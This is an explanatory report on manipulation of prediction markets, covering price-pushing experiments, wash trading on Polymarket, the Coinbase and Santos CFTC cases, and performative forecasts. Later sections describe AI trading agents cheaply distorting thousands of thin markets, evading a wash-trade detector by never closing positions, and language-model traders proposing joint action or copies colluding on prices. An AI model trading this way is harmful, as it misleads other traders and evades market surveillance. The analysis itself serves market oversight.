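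They also studied TradeSports, an Irish exchange, where in October 2004 a single trader drove the contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 points in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. A 13-point fall the month before took about 45 minutes to reverse. But the quick recovery in October hardly mattered if the trader wanted publicity, because the trades used only about $20,000 and got widespread press coverage, when a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal cost $200,000.

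Older cases are harder to interpret. Between 1880 and 1944, brokers and party officials bet openly on elections in New York, and in 1916 they staked $158 million (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 newspaper allegations of outright manipulation. In presidential races, the odds on the Democrat rose by about 12 points over two days around an alleged Democratic attempt to manipulate them, then fell back sharply. When Rhode and Strumpf included state and city races, the odds were still above their earlier range five days later, so local markets may have been easier to distort. But newspaper accusations are weak evidence, and genuine news could have caused some of these movements.

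*Manipulation in political stock markets* (Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel, 2004) reports evidence of manipulation in two markets on the 1999 Berlin state election. Deck and colleagues describe the effects as real but short-lived. In past cases like this one, it is difficult to say how much of a price change the manipulator caused, because we can't observe what the price would have done otherwise.

### Small markets that stayed wrong

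Rasooly and Rozzi solved that problem by randomizing, and their results are much less reassuring. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they experimented on 817 markets on Manifold, where users traded a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by five points, lower it by five points or leave it alone. The average price gap between the raised and lowered markets was ten points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

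Within a week, prices reversed by 33% in markets with an above-median number of traders and by 17% in the rest. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, prices reversed by only 37%. The reversal was 47% in markets where Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders an outside estimate to compare with the price, and 23% in other markets, though this difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.096).

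These markets were tiny, with 27 traders on average, and the researchers excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by five points. Traders have little reason to correct the price in a market that small. A $2 purchase that moves a contract from 50 to 55 cents buys about 3.8 contracts. If 50 cents was right, a trader who reverses the move can expect to make about ten cents, and may have to wait months for the contract to resolve.

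The result doesn't seem to depend on play money. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved partway back, but during the week or so the researchers could track them, they stayed higher on average in the markets pushed up than in those pushed down.

### A trader who kept defending a price

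In 2012 the Irish exchange Intrade hosted the largest market on the US presidential election, with about 6,300 accounts. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) used records of every transaction to identify one trader who kept supporting Mitt Romney's price and lost almost $7 million. A small trade would not have moved the price for long in this market, but this trader accounted for about a quarter of all the money bet on Romney, and a third in the last two weeks.

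On the afternoon of election day, Intrade had open orders to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 cents per dollar of payout and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71 cents. Buyers had to take all of those Obama contracts before they could push his price above 71 cents. Transaction records show that most of the orders came from the big Romney trader, who spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes that evening to hold the prices in place. Obama's price was climbing on Betfair, a British exchange, but it hardly moved on Intrade. The trader withdrew at about 9 p.m. Eastern time, as polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting, and Intrade's price quickly jumped to match Betfair's.

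The gap between the two exchanges had been 5 to 10 points for months. Buying Obama on Intrade and selling him on Betfair would have made a nearly certain profit, but it required full deposits on both exchanges and converting currency into pounds. On election night, buying up the offers would have taken more than $100,000, and traders couldn't get new money into Intrade at short notice. Few existing traders were inclined to switch sides, either, and 87% of traders never did so in the two years of trading.

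The trader's motive remains uncertain. Someone who simply believed Romney would win could have bought the same bet more cheaply on Betfair, although that was difficult for Americans. Hedging a bet that share prices would fall doesn't explain the trades well either. Romney contracts would have offset losses on such a bet only if share prices rose with Romney's chances, and in 2012 they tended to rise slightly with Obama's. Rothschild and Sethi think it more plausible that the trader was trying to keep up donations, morale and turnout, but they can't rule out sincere belief. They also doubt that the trading achieved any political goal, since people noticed the odd prices at the time.

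### When a big bet is just a big bet

In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one much richer "whale" who always valued the contract about ten cents too high. They varied the whale's share of the total money and found that it needed about 40% to cause a meaningful error in the price. The well-informed traders profited from the whale's mistakes.

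A simple formula explains most of this. In a simplified version of the model, each trader's order is proportional to their budget and to the gap between their valuation and the price. The price stops moving when the orders cancel out, which happens at the average valuation weighted by money. If everyone else is right on average, this gives

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's own error.

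A whale with 40% of the money who values a 50-cent contract at 60 cents therefore moves the price by four cents. So does a whale with 10% of the money who values it at 90 cents, so the 40% figure is not a general threshold. Smart and colleagues say it depends on the settings they chose. The formula also assumes that the whale still has money to trade and that nobody uses the price to form their valuation. In simulations where the other traders gave the price heavy weight in their valuations, errors faded more slowly, and in the most extreme case the price oscillated.

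A large bet makes the price more accurate if the trader's valuation is closer to the truth than everyone else's. In the best-known recent case, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024. Smart and colleagues report that this temporarily raised Trump's odds. The trader could have bet that much because the contract seemed underpriced or to make Trump look like the favorite. The bet paid off when Trump won, but one outcome can't show whether the earlier price was right.

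The size of a position shows that a trader could move the price, but not that they wanted to. The evidence of manipulation at Intrade was that the trader ignored a better price elsewhere, defended a particular price as news came in, and withdrew when the polls closed. An investigator would need similar details about the Polymarket trades before calling them manipulation.

### What separates the markets

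The studies may disagree partly because their sample sizes differ. Eleven trades in Iowa could be enough to detect a large effect that faded, but might be too few to detect a small, lasting one. With 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi could detect a distortion of a few points after two months.

The remaining differences make sense given what traders could earn by correcting the price. The 44-point crash on TradeSports was so large and sudden that traders could be fairly sure the price was wrong and could make a lot of money by buying. A five-point move on Manifold could easily have been someone's honest opinion, and traders could earn only cents by reversing it. Smaller pushes may therefore last longer than bigger ones, a possibility Rasooly and Rozzi also raise. Having many traders helps because they bring more money to correct the price, and an outside estimate helps by making them more confident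 that the price is wrong.

Intrade had plenty of traders and an outside estimate from Betfair, but its price stayed wrong because the manipulator kept adding money faster than other traders could. So how long a distortion lasts in a large market depends mostly on how much the manipulator is willing to lose, while a single cheap trade may be enough to distort the price in a small one.

### When AI agents trade in thousands of small markets

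Moving small markets is tedious for a person, who has to find them, read their rules and place orders to change prices that few people look at. An AI agent could do this across thousands of markets at little extra cost. At the average cost in the real-money Manifold experiment, moving 1,000 markets by four points would tie up $15,720, but the agent could expect to get most of that back. If each price started at 50 cents and was correct, the agent would overpay by an average of two cents on about 30 contracts per market, for an expected loss of roughly $600 in total. Fees at Kalshi's rate for taking standing offers would add about $530.

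An operator might think this worthwhile if the prices helped its publishing business, for instance by making the market appear to agree with its forecasts.

AI agents can also look for mistakes in thousands of small markets, and because they need only seconds of computing time, smaller profits are worthwhile for them than for a person. But fees limit which mistakes are worth correcting. Reversing one of those four-point pushes would earn about 60 cents before fees, but Kalshi's fee for taking standing offers would be about 53 cents. An agent that posted its own offers and waited would keep about 47 cents, if anyone accepted them. Manipulators could therefore avoid correction by keeping each push small enough that fees would take most of the profit from reversing it.

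The correcting agent also has to know that the price is wrong. A four-point error is small compared with the typical errors of AI forecasters, and Raven-Agent was often most wrong where it disagreed most with the market. Looking for sudden price moves without any news might work better. In Arora and Malpani's test bed, a simple rule of buying after dips and selling after rises made a profit, though only across four events. When Rasooly and Rozzi ran their main experiment, bots already did a large share of the trading on Manifold and tried to exploit mispriced contracts, yet more than half of the distortion remained after 60 days. That result may now be too pessimistic, because today's agents are much better at judging whether a price makes sense.

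However, agents would make the problem worse if they relied on the market price when forming their forecasts, as Dominus found ordinary models do. A market full of such agents would resemble the simulations in which traders adopt the price as their own belief and the price never moves back after a trader pushes it. An operator can avoid this by having the agent forecast before it sees the price.

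AI could help most by supplying independent forecasts for markets that have none. The Metaculus comparison suggests that an outside estimate makes a price harder to distort, and AI systems can now produce one cheaply for almost any question. That protection fails if the operator pushing the price also publishes the forecast. Traders who checked the suspicious price against the forecast would find that the two agreed, and might take this as confirmation. In Iowa, the effect of planted trades that moved two linked markets together took about a day to fade, probably because the trades looked more like real information.

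## Trades between accounts of the same owner, and between copies of one agent

The manipulators in those markets had to trade with real people, who could profit from the distortion. An operator with two accounts can avoid this by trading between them.

### How a wash trade works

Suppose the last trade in a thin market was at 50 cents, the highest bid is 45 cents and the lowest offer is 62. One operator owns accounts A and B. Account A posts an order to buy 1,000 NO contracts at 40 cents, which amounts to offering YES at 60. Account B immediately buys 1,000 YES at that price. The exchange takes $400 from A and $600 from B and creates 1,000 pairs of YES and NO contracts. One of the accounts will collect $1,000 at resolution, so the operator has risked nothing. But the public record now shows 1,000 contracts traded at 60 cents, a price that no independent trader paid.

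The operator can get its money back early by having both accounts sell, which cancels the pairs and brings the recorded volume to 2,000 contracts. At Kalshi's fee rates, the round trip costs about $42. The price has to lie between the best bid and the best offer, because if a stranger were offering YES at 51 cents, B would buy from the stranger instead. A stranger's order can also arrive between A's and B's, leaving the operator with a real position.

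A dual-role operator could quote the 60-cent price as confirmation of its own forecast. High volume would also help the operator, because readers take heavy trading as a sign that many people stand behind a price. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study of Polymarket's blockchain venue, notes that Polymarket's home page ranks markets by the past day's volume. The study also reports that many Polymarket users expected the company to give away crypto tokens based on past trading, and that Kalshi began paying volume incentives in September 2025, though only for trades between 3 and 97 cents. Such rewards make heavy trading harder to interpret. In September 2026, Kalshi published an explanation of its liquidity incentives to rebut rumors of wash trading in its perpetual futures, which are a separate product from event contracts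 (Kalshi, 2026).

The Commodity Exchange Act bans wash trades in 7 U.S.C. §6c(a)(2)(A)(i). The CFTC's glossary describes them as transactions entered "to give the appearance that purchases and sales have been made", which implies a purpose. The futures exchange operator CME Group also defines them by the trader's intent. Accidental trades between two programs owned by the same company may therefore fall outside these definitions.

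### How much of Polymarket's volume was fake

Sirolly and colleagues analyzed every order-book trade on the venue from November 2022 to October 2025, about 29 billion contracts. The blockchain records which wallets traded but not who owns them. Wash traders tend to close their positions quickly, which frees the money for more trades. Honest market makers also tend to do this, because they profit by buying and reselling, but wash traders deal mostly with each other.

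The method gives each wallet a starting score between 0 and 1, the share of its volume in markets where it closed out a position. It then recalculates every score repeatedly:

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of the wallet's trading partners.

A market maker that closes every position starts at 1. If its trading partners are ordinary people whose scores average 0.3, its score falls to 0.65. Two wallets that close every position and trade only with each other stay at 1. Once the scores settle, the method flags trades in which both wallets score above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, at the value that minimizes trading between suspected wash traders and everyone else.

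Some of the patterns are hard to explain innocently. Two wallets called MAY175 and MAY176 passed 7,291 contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour, until an outsider's order interrupted them. They produced about 656,000 contracts of volume with roughly $7,200. Polymarket charged no fees, but the same trades would have cost about $960 at Kalshi's rates. In a thin market on a football award, trades between linked wallets moved the recorded YES price from 5.1 cents to 1.6 and back to 5.6 within 16 minutes.

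The study classifies 24% of all contracts traded as likely wash trades. The weekly share began rising in July 2024, peaked near 60% in December, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% by early October. Over the whole period, the share was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in politics and 3% in crypto. Fewer than one market in ten had any flagged trades.

These percentages count contracts, not dollars, and wash traders often choose contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. For example, traders exchanged 326.5 million contracts on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election, for only $2.6 million in total. The method flags 98.5% of that volume. Anyone who used Polymarket's volume to judge how seriously to take the market's price would have been badly misled, but very little money was involved.

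No one can check the estimates against a list of proven wash trades, but transfers of money between wallets partly confirm them. These transfers link a network of 1,028 wallets, including the MAY accounts, which traded 792 million contracts and lost only $511 overall. The method flags 99.9% of the trading inside that network. But it misses a group of about 1,800 wallets entirely, because the wallet at the center always kept at least 3,000 contracts and so never closed its position. An AI agent could easily avoid detection the same way.

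Other methods give very different figures. The crypto research firm Chaos Labs told Fortune (2024) that about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market was probably wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues flag none in the largest presidential markets, where no cutoff separated suspicious wallets from ordinary ones well enough. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a median wash share of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets, with a maximum of 22.2%. It counts only trades within one wallet and trades between pairs of wallets that quickly reverse them, so its figures are lower bounds. The low median is also compatible with the Columbia total, since the flagged trades are concentrated in a small share of markets.

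Polymarket has blocked wallets from trading with themselves since April 2023, but someone with 200 wallets can still trade between them. Sirolly and colleagues can't tell whether detected wash trading fell in spring 2025 because of a crackdown or because traders got better at evading detection. In October 2025 Polymarket confirmed that it would give away tokens, which gives traders more reason to inflate their volume unless the company excludes wash trades from the reward.

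### Two programs that met by accident

The closest precedent for agents that trade with each other unintentionally is the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, which settled a case against the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in March 2021. Between January 2015 and September 2018, Coinbase ran two automated trading programs on GDAX, an exchange it owned. One, Hedger, bought and sold digital assets to keep enough stock for Coinbase's brokerage customers. The other, Replicator, copied other traders' orders from busy order books into quieter ones to make trading there easier.

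Each program had a legitimate purpose, but their orders sometimes matched each other, so Coinbase traded with itself. Coinbase disclosed in GDAX's rules that it traded on the exchange, but not that it used more than one program and more than one account. It included these trades in the prices and volumes on its website and in the data it supplied to outside services, including the publishers of two Bitcoin price indexes.

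The CFTC found that Coinbase had recklessly delivered false, misleading or inaccurate market reports, in violation of Rule 180.1(a)(4). It did not find that Coinbase meant the two programs to trade with each other. In its order, the CFTC wrote that the programs matched "despite their independent purposes" and did not call those matches wash trades.

The CFTC does use the term "wash trading" for the trades of a former employee, who exchanged Litecoin for Bitcoin between personal accounts for six weeks in 2016. The employee intended the orders to match and wanted a newly listed market to look active. On some days these trades made up as much as 99% of the volume. The CFTC found that this was a manipulative or deceptive device under another part of the rule, and held Coinbase liable because the employee had acted within the scope of the job. The CFTC's press release (2021) also attributes wash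 trading only to the employee. Coinbase paid $6.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

An operator could trade with itself without noticing, as in the first half of this case. Suppose it runs one agent that buys contracts its forecasts show to be underpriced and another that posts standing offers to earn the spread. If the second agent supplies 40% of the offers in a thin market, about 40% of the first agent's purchases there will be from the second. Under the reasoning in the Coinbase order, the lack of a plan for the agents to trade with each other would be a defense to a charge of wash trading, but not necessarily to one of false reporting.

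Still, the reporting violation may be harder to apply to an operator trading on Kalshi. Coinbase ran the exchange and sent out the data, while the operator only places orders and Kalshi publishes the results. Rule 180.1 also covers anyone who causes a false report to be delivered, but the Coinbase order doesn't establish how broadly that provision applies. A dual-role operator is closer to Coinbase's position than other traders are, because it also publishes forecasts. If its forecast page cites a price or volume that its own accounts produced, and its logs show those trades, it would have trouble arguing that it wasn't reckless.

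The order is a settlement, so no court has reviewed its reasoning. Rosen (2021), in *Controversy looms as Coinbase agrees to pay CFTC $6.5 million*, reports a further reservation from CFTC Commissioner Dawn Stump, who pointed out that the agency doesn't regulate exchanges such as Coinbase. Her reservation matters less for trades on Kalshi and Polymarket US, which the CFTC does regulate.

### What self-match prevention can't catch

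Exchanges can stop accidental trades of this kind with self-match prevention, which compares the owner's identifier on a new order with the one on the standing order it would match. If the identifiers are the same, the exchange cancels one or both orders instead of recording a trade. A shared identifier for Hedger and Replicator would have prevented the matches. The check works only if the exchange's identity records show which accounts have the same owner.

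Two separate owners can get around a rule against trades between accounts of the same owner by agreeing to trade back and forth. If each account ends with the position it started with, this is still wash trading, but an investigator has to prove the agreement from messages or from the pattern of trades. AI agents that can send messages might propose such a deal. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) describes an experiment in which simulated traders run by a small language model could send each other one message per round. Most of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and when the researchers forced one trader to stop cooperating, the others did nothing in response.

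Copies of one model can also trade with each other when their owners have never been in contact. Suppose two customers of an AI company each run its trading agent. One customer needs cash, so that customer's copy sells 500 YES contracts at 55 cents, and the other copy buys them. The identifiers differ, so the exchange allows the trade. It should, because the risk has passed from one owner to another. But the price carries less information than one agreed by two independent traders, because both copies relied on the same model's estimate.

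Such trades could also make real wash trading harder to detect. If AI agents come to do most of the trading in small markets, honest agents that close their positions quickly will trade mainly with other agents that do the same, so the Columbia method would give them high scores.

### Collusion without an agreement

Similar agents might also learn to avoid competing with each other. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth. If they trade heavily on that knowledge, the price quickly reflects it and their profit shrinks. They earn more if they all hold back, because the price stays wrong, but each is tempted to trade more than the others.

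The traders were Q-learning programs, which keep a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. They usually choose the most profitable action and occasionally try one at random. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate, yet they earned more than traders competing with each other would have. Prices became less informative and the market less liquid.

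When others did little random trading, the programs learned something like a threat. They held back as long as prices moved moderately, and traded aggressively after a large move suggested that one of them had stopped holding back. With more random trading, they held back because of a flaw in how they learned. A large order sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck, so the program gave it a low value and rarely tried it again. Lucky results didn't have the opposite effect, because the program repeated those orders until it learned their true value. As a result, all the programs became too cautious, which benefited them all.

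Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves say there was none. This is a reasonable point about the word, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learning flaw might not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier research. But other traders face worse prices whether or not it is called collusion, and Dou and colleagues argue that antitrust law, which focuses on communication or shared intent, leaves the problem largely unaddressed.

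The distinction between a learning flaw and a threat of retaliation matters for choosing a remedy, and Tran and Yu tested it directly. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to deviate from the collusive pattern for a single round, and compared its rival's behavior with and without the change. In their main trading market, Q-learning programs had gone 86% of the way from competitive trading to a full cartel. The rival never reacted, and deviating was profitable, so the learning flaw explained the result and there was no threat to remove. With less random trading, the rival reacted weakly, but deviating was still profitable.

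Language models not trained for the task, including GPT-5.5, did not punish rivals in the trading market unless told to, and they earned no more than competitive traders would. Newer models may behave differently, as GPT-5.2 did in a separate price-setting game. It fully matched a rival's price cut, though it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

The most relevant result for copies comes from the same pricing game. Tran and Yu trained a very small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and in most runs the model learned to match the cuts. When two copies of the trained model then played each other, they kept prices high and responded to each other's cuts, so a 10% cut lost money in four of nine runs. The training had not rewarded them for colluding with a copy.

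These results apply only partly to prediction markets. Dou and colleagues' programs trade a new short-lived asset every round, which resembles hourly contracts on the price of Bitcoin more than a single contract on an election. Q-learning also needs far more practice than most trading agents get; Tran and Yu's programs played millions of rounds. An operator would come closest to the conditions in these experiments if it trained an agent on the agent's own profits, in recurring contracts with few informed rivals. An operator that only prompts a general-purpose model has less reason to worry about learned collusion.

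### Shared mistakes

A more immediate problem is that copies make the same mistakes. Markets can produce good prices from mediocre traders because the traders' errors partly cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this depends on the errors being independent. Agents that run the same model or learned from similar data may make correlated errors.

Suppose *n* traders with equal money each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ. If the price is their average valuation, its typical error is

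σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

With 100 traders, a σ of ten cents and independent errors, the price is typically off by one cent. If ρ is 0.5, it is off by about seven cents, and adding another thousand traders of the same kind barely helps. With identical copies, the error stays at ten cents. The copies would have 100 different owners and trade plenty of volume, but the price would be no more accurate than one model's forecast. Traders who use other methods could profit by correcting the price if they have enough money.

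A published number can make agents behave more alike. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompts of 19 small trained models, 12 adopted it and kept using it instead of the price they had learned. Those models are far smaller than the ones commercial agents use, but if larger agents respond similarly to a published forecast, their trades would still be real changes of ownership, so neither self-match prevention nor the ban on wash trades would apply.

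## Statements and forecasts that change the outcome

A false forecast or a planted trade distorts a contract's price only until the contract resolves. But a publisher that can influence the event, or the data used to settle the contract, can change the payout itself. It might control the event outright, as a speaker controls the words of a speech. Its forecast might lead other people to act in ways that make the event more or less likely. Or it might supply the map, ranking or measurement that the exchange uses to settle the contract. In all these cases, the publisher can hold its contracts and collect the payout, instead of having to sell them before the outcome is known.

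### When the speaker controls the event

In February 2026 George Santos, a former congressman from New York, traded Kalshi contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on February 24. The CFTC settled charges against him on July 31, in its first case alleging manipulation of a prediction market. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) summarizes the posts and trades described in the order. Santos began buying YES on February 12. Early on February 22, he asked his followers on X whether he should wear a muted suit to the speech or a "bedazzled" one. The YES price rose sharply within hours, and he sold his whole position. He made roughly $3,500, according to Grigera Naón's *Kalshi CEO clashes with disgraced former Congressman George Santos* (2026).

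The next day Santos posted that his trip had become "a nightmare" and suggested that the weather might cancel the speech, and YES fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting he would attend, and YES rose again. About 40 minutes after the video, he started buying NO. Grigera Naón reports that Santos no longer had valid flight or train tickets when he made these assurances, and that he spent more than $8,500 on over 23,000 NO contracts. On the day of the speech he posted that watching it "from an airport tv was not part of the plan", and he sold after NO rose.

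These trades follow both sequences a dishonest forecaster could use. With the suit post, Santos bought, published and then sold. With the video, he published before buying, because a higher YES price made NO cheaper.

His total profit was $17,569.98 (Randall, 2026, *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*). Subtracting the $3,500 leaves a profit of about $14,000 on NO contracts that had cost about 37 cents each, so he must have sold them for roughly 98 cents. Holding them until they paid $1 would have earned him a few hundred dollars more. A rule that made traders hold to resolution would therefore not have prevented most of his profit.

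The CFTC charged Santos with manipulative conduct under Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and two parts of Rule 180.1. According to the order, as quoted by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026), Santos "made public statements, including material misrepresentations and omissions", to influence the market. The agency said that he acted "willfully or, at the very least, recklessly" (The Block, *Former Rep. George Santos agrees to pay $35,000 in CFTC settlement*, 2026). Akin Gump explains that an insider-trading charge would have been awkward because it normally requires misusing information that belongs to another person, and Santos's travel plans were his own.

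Santos gave up his profit and paid a $17,500 penalty, about $35,000 in total. He also accepted a cease-and-desist order and a three-year ban from trading on CFTC-registered platforms, without admitting the findings. His lawyer told The Block that Santos had meant to go, that winter storms kept disrupting the journey, and that he "logically adopted a no position" once he realized he couldn't get there safely. This explains why he changed sides, but not why, after his tickets had fallen through, he told people he was coming. Because he settled, no court has weighed his account against the findings.

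The order is based on what Santos said, and the CFTC did not need to show that he stayed away because he wanted to win the bet. It would be harder to bring a case against someone who bought NO, said nothing and stayed at home. Akin Gump thinks traders who act to influence an event they have bet on could be charged with manipulation, but the Santos settlement doesn't test whether that theory holds when the trader has made no misleading statements.

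Kalshi's rules are much broader. Rule 5.17(z) bars anyone with influence over an outcome from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Under this rule, Kalshi had already suspended two political candidates for five years each and fined them $2,246.36 and $6,229.30 for trading on their own candidacies. Kalshi's surveillance staff spotted Santos's trades and referred them to the CFTC. Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action*, effective August 28, bans Santos permanently and fines him $71,356, four times Kalshi's estimate of his profit. Kalshi's power to fine traders comes with its federal license, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*.

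Under the CFTC's sanctions alone, a trader in Santos's position gains about $17,500 if nobody notices and loses about the same amount if someone does, so the scheme breaks even at a 50% chance of detection. Kalshi's fine, if the trader pays it, strengthens deterrence by lowering the break-even chance to about 17%.

### What exchanges must show about "mention" contracts

On September 22, 2026, the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight issued Staff Letter 26-27, an advisory on what traders call "mention markets". It covers contracts on whether a person will say certain words, attend or appear at an event, or otherwise interact with another person, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts* (2026).

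The advisory neither bans them nor creates new legal duties. As Randall explains, it tells exchanges that the staff will presume these contracts are susceptible to manipulation. The Commodity Exchange Act already forbids exchanges to list contracts that are "readily susceptible" to it, a requirement known as Core Principle 3. An exchange can normally list a contract quickly by certifying for itself that the contract complies with the law. For a mention contract, it now has to show why the presumption is wrong. The staff will consider

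- whether the person has independent legal, professional or fiduciary duties that would credibly deter them from manipulating the contract;
- whether someone else could pressure or trick the person into saying the words or staying away;
- whether outsiders can verify what the person did, and whether many people will be watching;
- whether the exchange has designed its surveillance and position limits for that particular contract, for example by using public disclosure records to identify likely insiders.

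A contract on which words a Federal Reserve chair uses at a press conference should do fairly well on these tests, because the chair has legal duties and speaks on camera. Staff who have read the script in advance could still trade on it, though. A contract on a podcast host's catchphrase should do badly, because the host may have no relevant duties and a listener could get the host to say it just by asking a question.

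The advisory contrasts these contracts with ones on interest rates, elections or sports scores, which no single person controls. But a forecaster who doesn't control an event can still influence it if enough people act on the forecast.

### When the forecast changes what readers do

A forecast that affects the event it describes is called "performative". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into machine learning. For example, if a trusted forecaster says that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. A forecast that the bank was safe would also have proved correct, because depositors would have kept their money there and the bank would have survived.

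Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published probability of failure is below 50%, and a 90% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both accurate, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster with no stake has a moral reason to publish 10%, but the score gives it no reason to prefer either. Now suppose the forecaster has bought 10,000 YES contracts at 10 cents each. Publishing 90% and holding the contracts gives it an expected profit of $8,000. No scoring penalty, however large, can deter this, and even a perfect accuracy record would not reveal it, because the 90% forecast is accurate.

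Most forecasts have far less influence than that. But with even slight influence, the Brier score no longer guarantees that honesty pays best. Write *f*(*r*) for the event's actual probability once the forecaster has published *r*. The expected score becomes

*f*(*r*)(1 − *f*(*r*)) + (*r* − *f*(*r*))².

The second term still penalizes inaccuracy, but the forecaster can now lower the first term by making the event more predictable, and will accept a little inaccuracy to do so.

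Suppose *f*(*r*) = 0.42 + 0.3*r*, so that each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the actual probability. The only self-consistent forecast, where *r* = *f*(*r*), is 60%. A forecaster who cares only about the Brier score will publish 67.5%, which makes the actual probability about 62%. If the forecaster also holds 10,000 YES contracts until resolution, and a full point of Brier score is worth $20,000, as in the earlier examples, it will publish about 86% and raise the actual probability to about 68%. Compared with publishing 60%, this makes the contracts worth $788 more on average, while the worse score costs $236.

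| What the forecaster is paid for | Published forecast | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Matching its own effect exactly | 60% | 60% |
| Brier score only | 67.5% | 62% |
| Brier score and 10,000 YES contracts held to resolution | 86% | 68% |

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied how far a better scoring rule can fix this. They proved that for yes/no questions, if the forecast's influence is bounded, some proper scoring rules make the forecaster's best report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent forecast. They also proved that no scoring rule can guarantee this when there are more than two possible outcomes, such as in an election with three candidates. In their simulations with ordinary rules, the errors were often larger than 5 to 10 percentage points.

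The yes/no result relies on a rule that penalizes inaccuracy heavily compared with what the forecaster gains from a more predictable event. For a forecast *r*, one such rule pays *e*^(*cr*)(1 + *c*(1 − *r*)) if the event happens and *e*^(*cr*)(1 − *cr*) if it doesn't, where a higher *c* makes the rule stricter. In the example above, the gap between the forecast and the actual probability is 0.3/*c*, so setting *c* to 30 reduces it to one percentage point. But at that setting, the penalty for a small misreport is about ten trillion times smaller near 0% than near 100%, so the rule would be very hard to use for real payments.

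The theorem also doesn't cover a forecaster with a trading position, who may accept a worse score for a larger profit. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, showing that the forecaster will be close to one of them doesn't show which one. The bank example doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because moving the forecast from 49% to 50% raises the risk of failure by 80 percentage points.

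### How much do public probabilities change events?

Nechepurenko argues that a visible market price can become a focal point, a signal that people use to coordinate because they know others have seen it too. For example, many donors might privately doubt a candidate but keep giving until they learn that other donors have doubts. A price makes those doubts public. The forecast can be self-fulfilling if donors then abandon the candidate, or self-defeating if alarmed supporters give more.

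The main example is President Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election. Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% before the June debate to roughly 50% the next day, and bets on related contracts approached $80 million by early July. Nechepurenko says the market became part of how donors, journalists and party officials judged Biden's chances, but not that it caused the panic among Democrats. These groups had also seen the debate, so the episode can't show how much the price influenced them.

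The paper's Signal Credibility Index, which is meant to identify the price moves that matter, is speculative. It multiplies three quantities: how far a price move persists, how much of the trading is on one side, and how widely the trading is spread among traders. The jump in Donald Trump's price after the July assassination attempt scores about 0.68, and the jump after the debate about 0.15. But Nechepurenko had no figures for how concentrated the trading was and assumed a moderate level for all the events. Nechepurenko also judged one-sidedness qualitatively. The "social force" listed for each event is a prediction from the index, not a measurement of what donors or journalists did. The debate's low score is also odd, because the debate led to Biden's withdrawal, though the score comes from the contract on Trump winning rather than the one on Biden withdrawing.

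An operator could also fake a high score. One-sided buying counts as a sign of consensus in the index, though according to the paper it can equally be a sign of manipulation in a thin market. The adjustment for concentration is meant to help with this, but if an operator spread the buying across many accounts, it would look like the work of many separate traders.

Nechepurenko reports that earlier research found that public forecasts have mixed and often overstated effects on behavior, and that political elites respond much more than voters do. So a forecast is unlikely to swing a national election directly, but it is more likely to affect a decision that depends on a few people who watch one another, such as whether a candidate drops out or whether investors rescue a struggling company. Contracts on those decisions are also often thinly traded.

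### When the publisher supplies the record

Changing the source that settles a contract can be as profitable as changing the event. In November 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Russian forces would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. It relied on an online map kept by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Around the deadline, the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town. The institute later said that someone had made an unauthorized edit on the night of November 15 and that staff had removed it before the next day's work began. The timing suggests that the edit was meant to affect the contract, but it doesn't prove that whoever made it had money on the outcome.

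In April 2026, the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint over suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket used the sensor's readings to settle its contracts on the daily high in Paris, and the readings had jumped abruptly on days when some traders had bet on unusually high temperatures. The complaint is only an allegation, so it is weaker evidence than the institute's admission that someone had altered its map.

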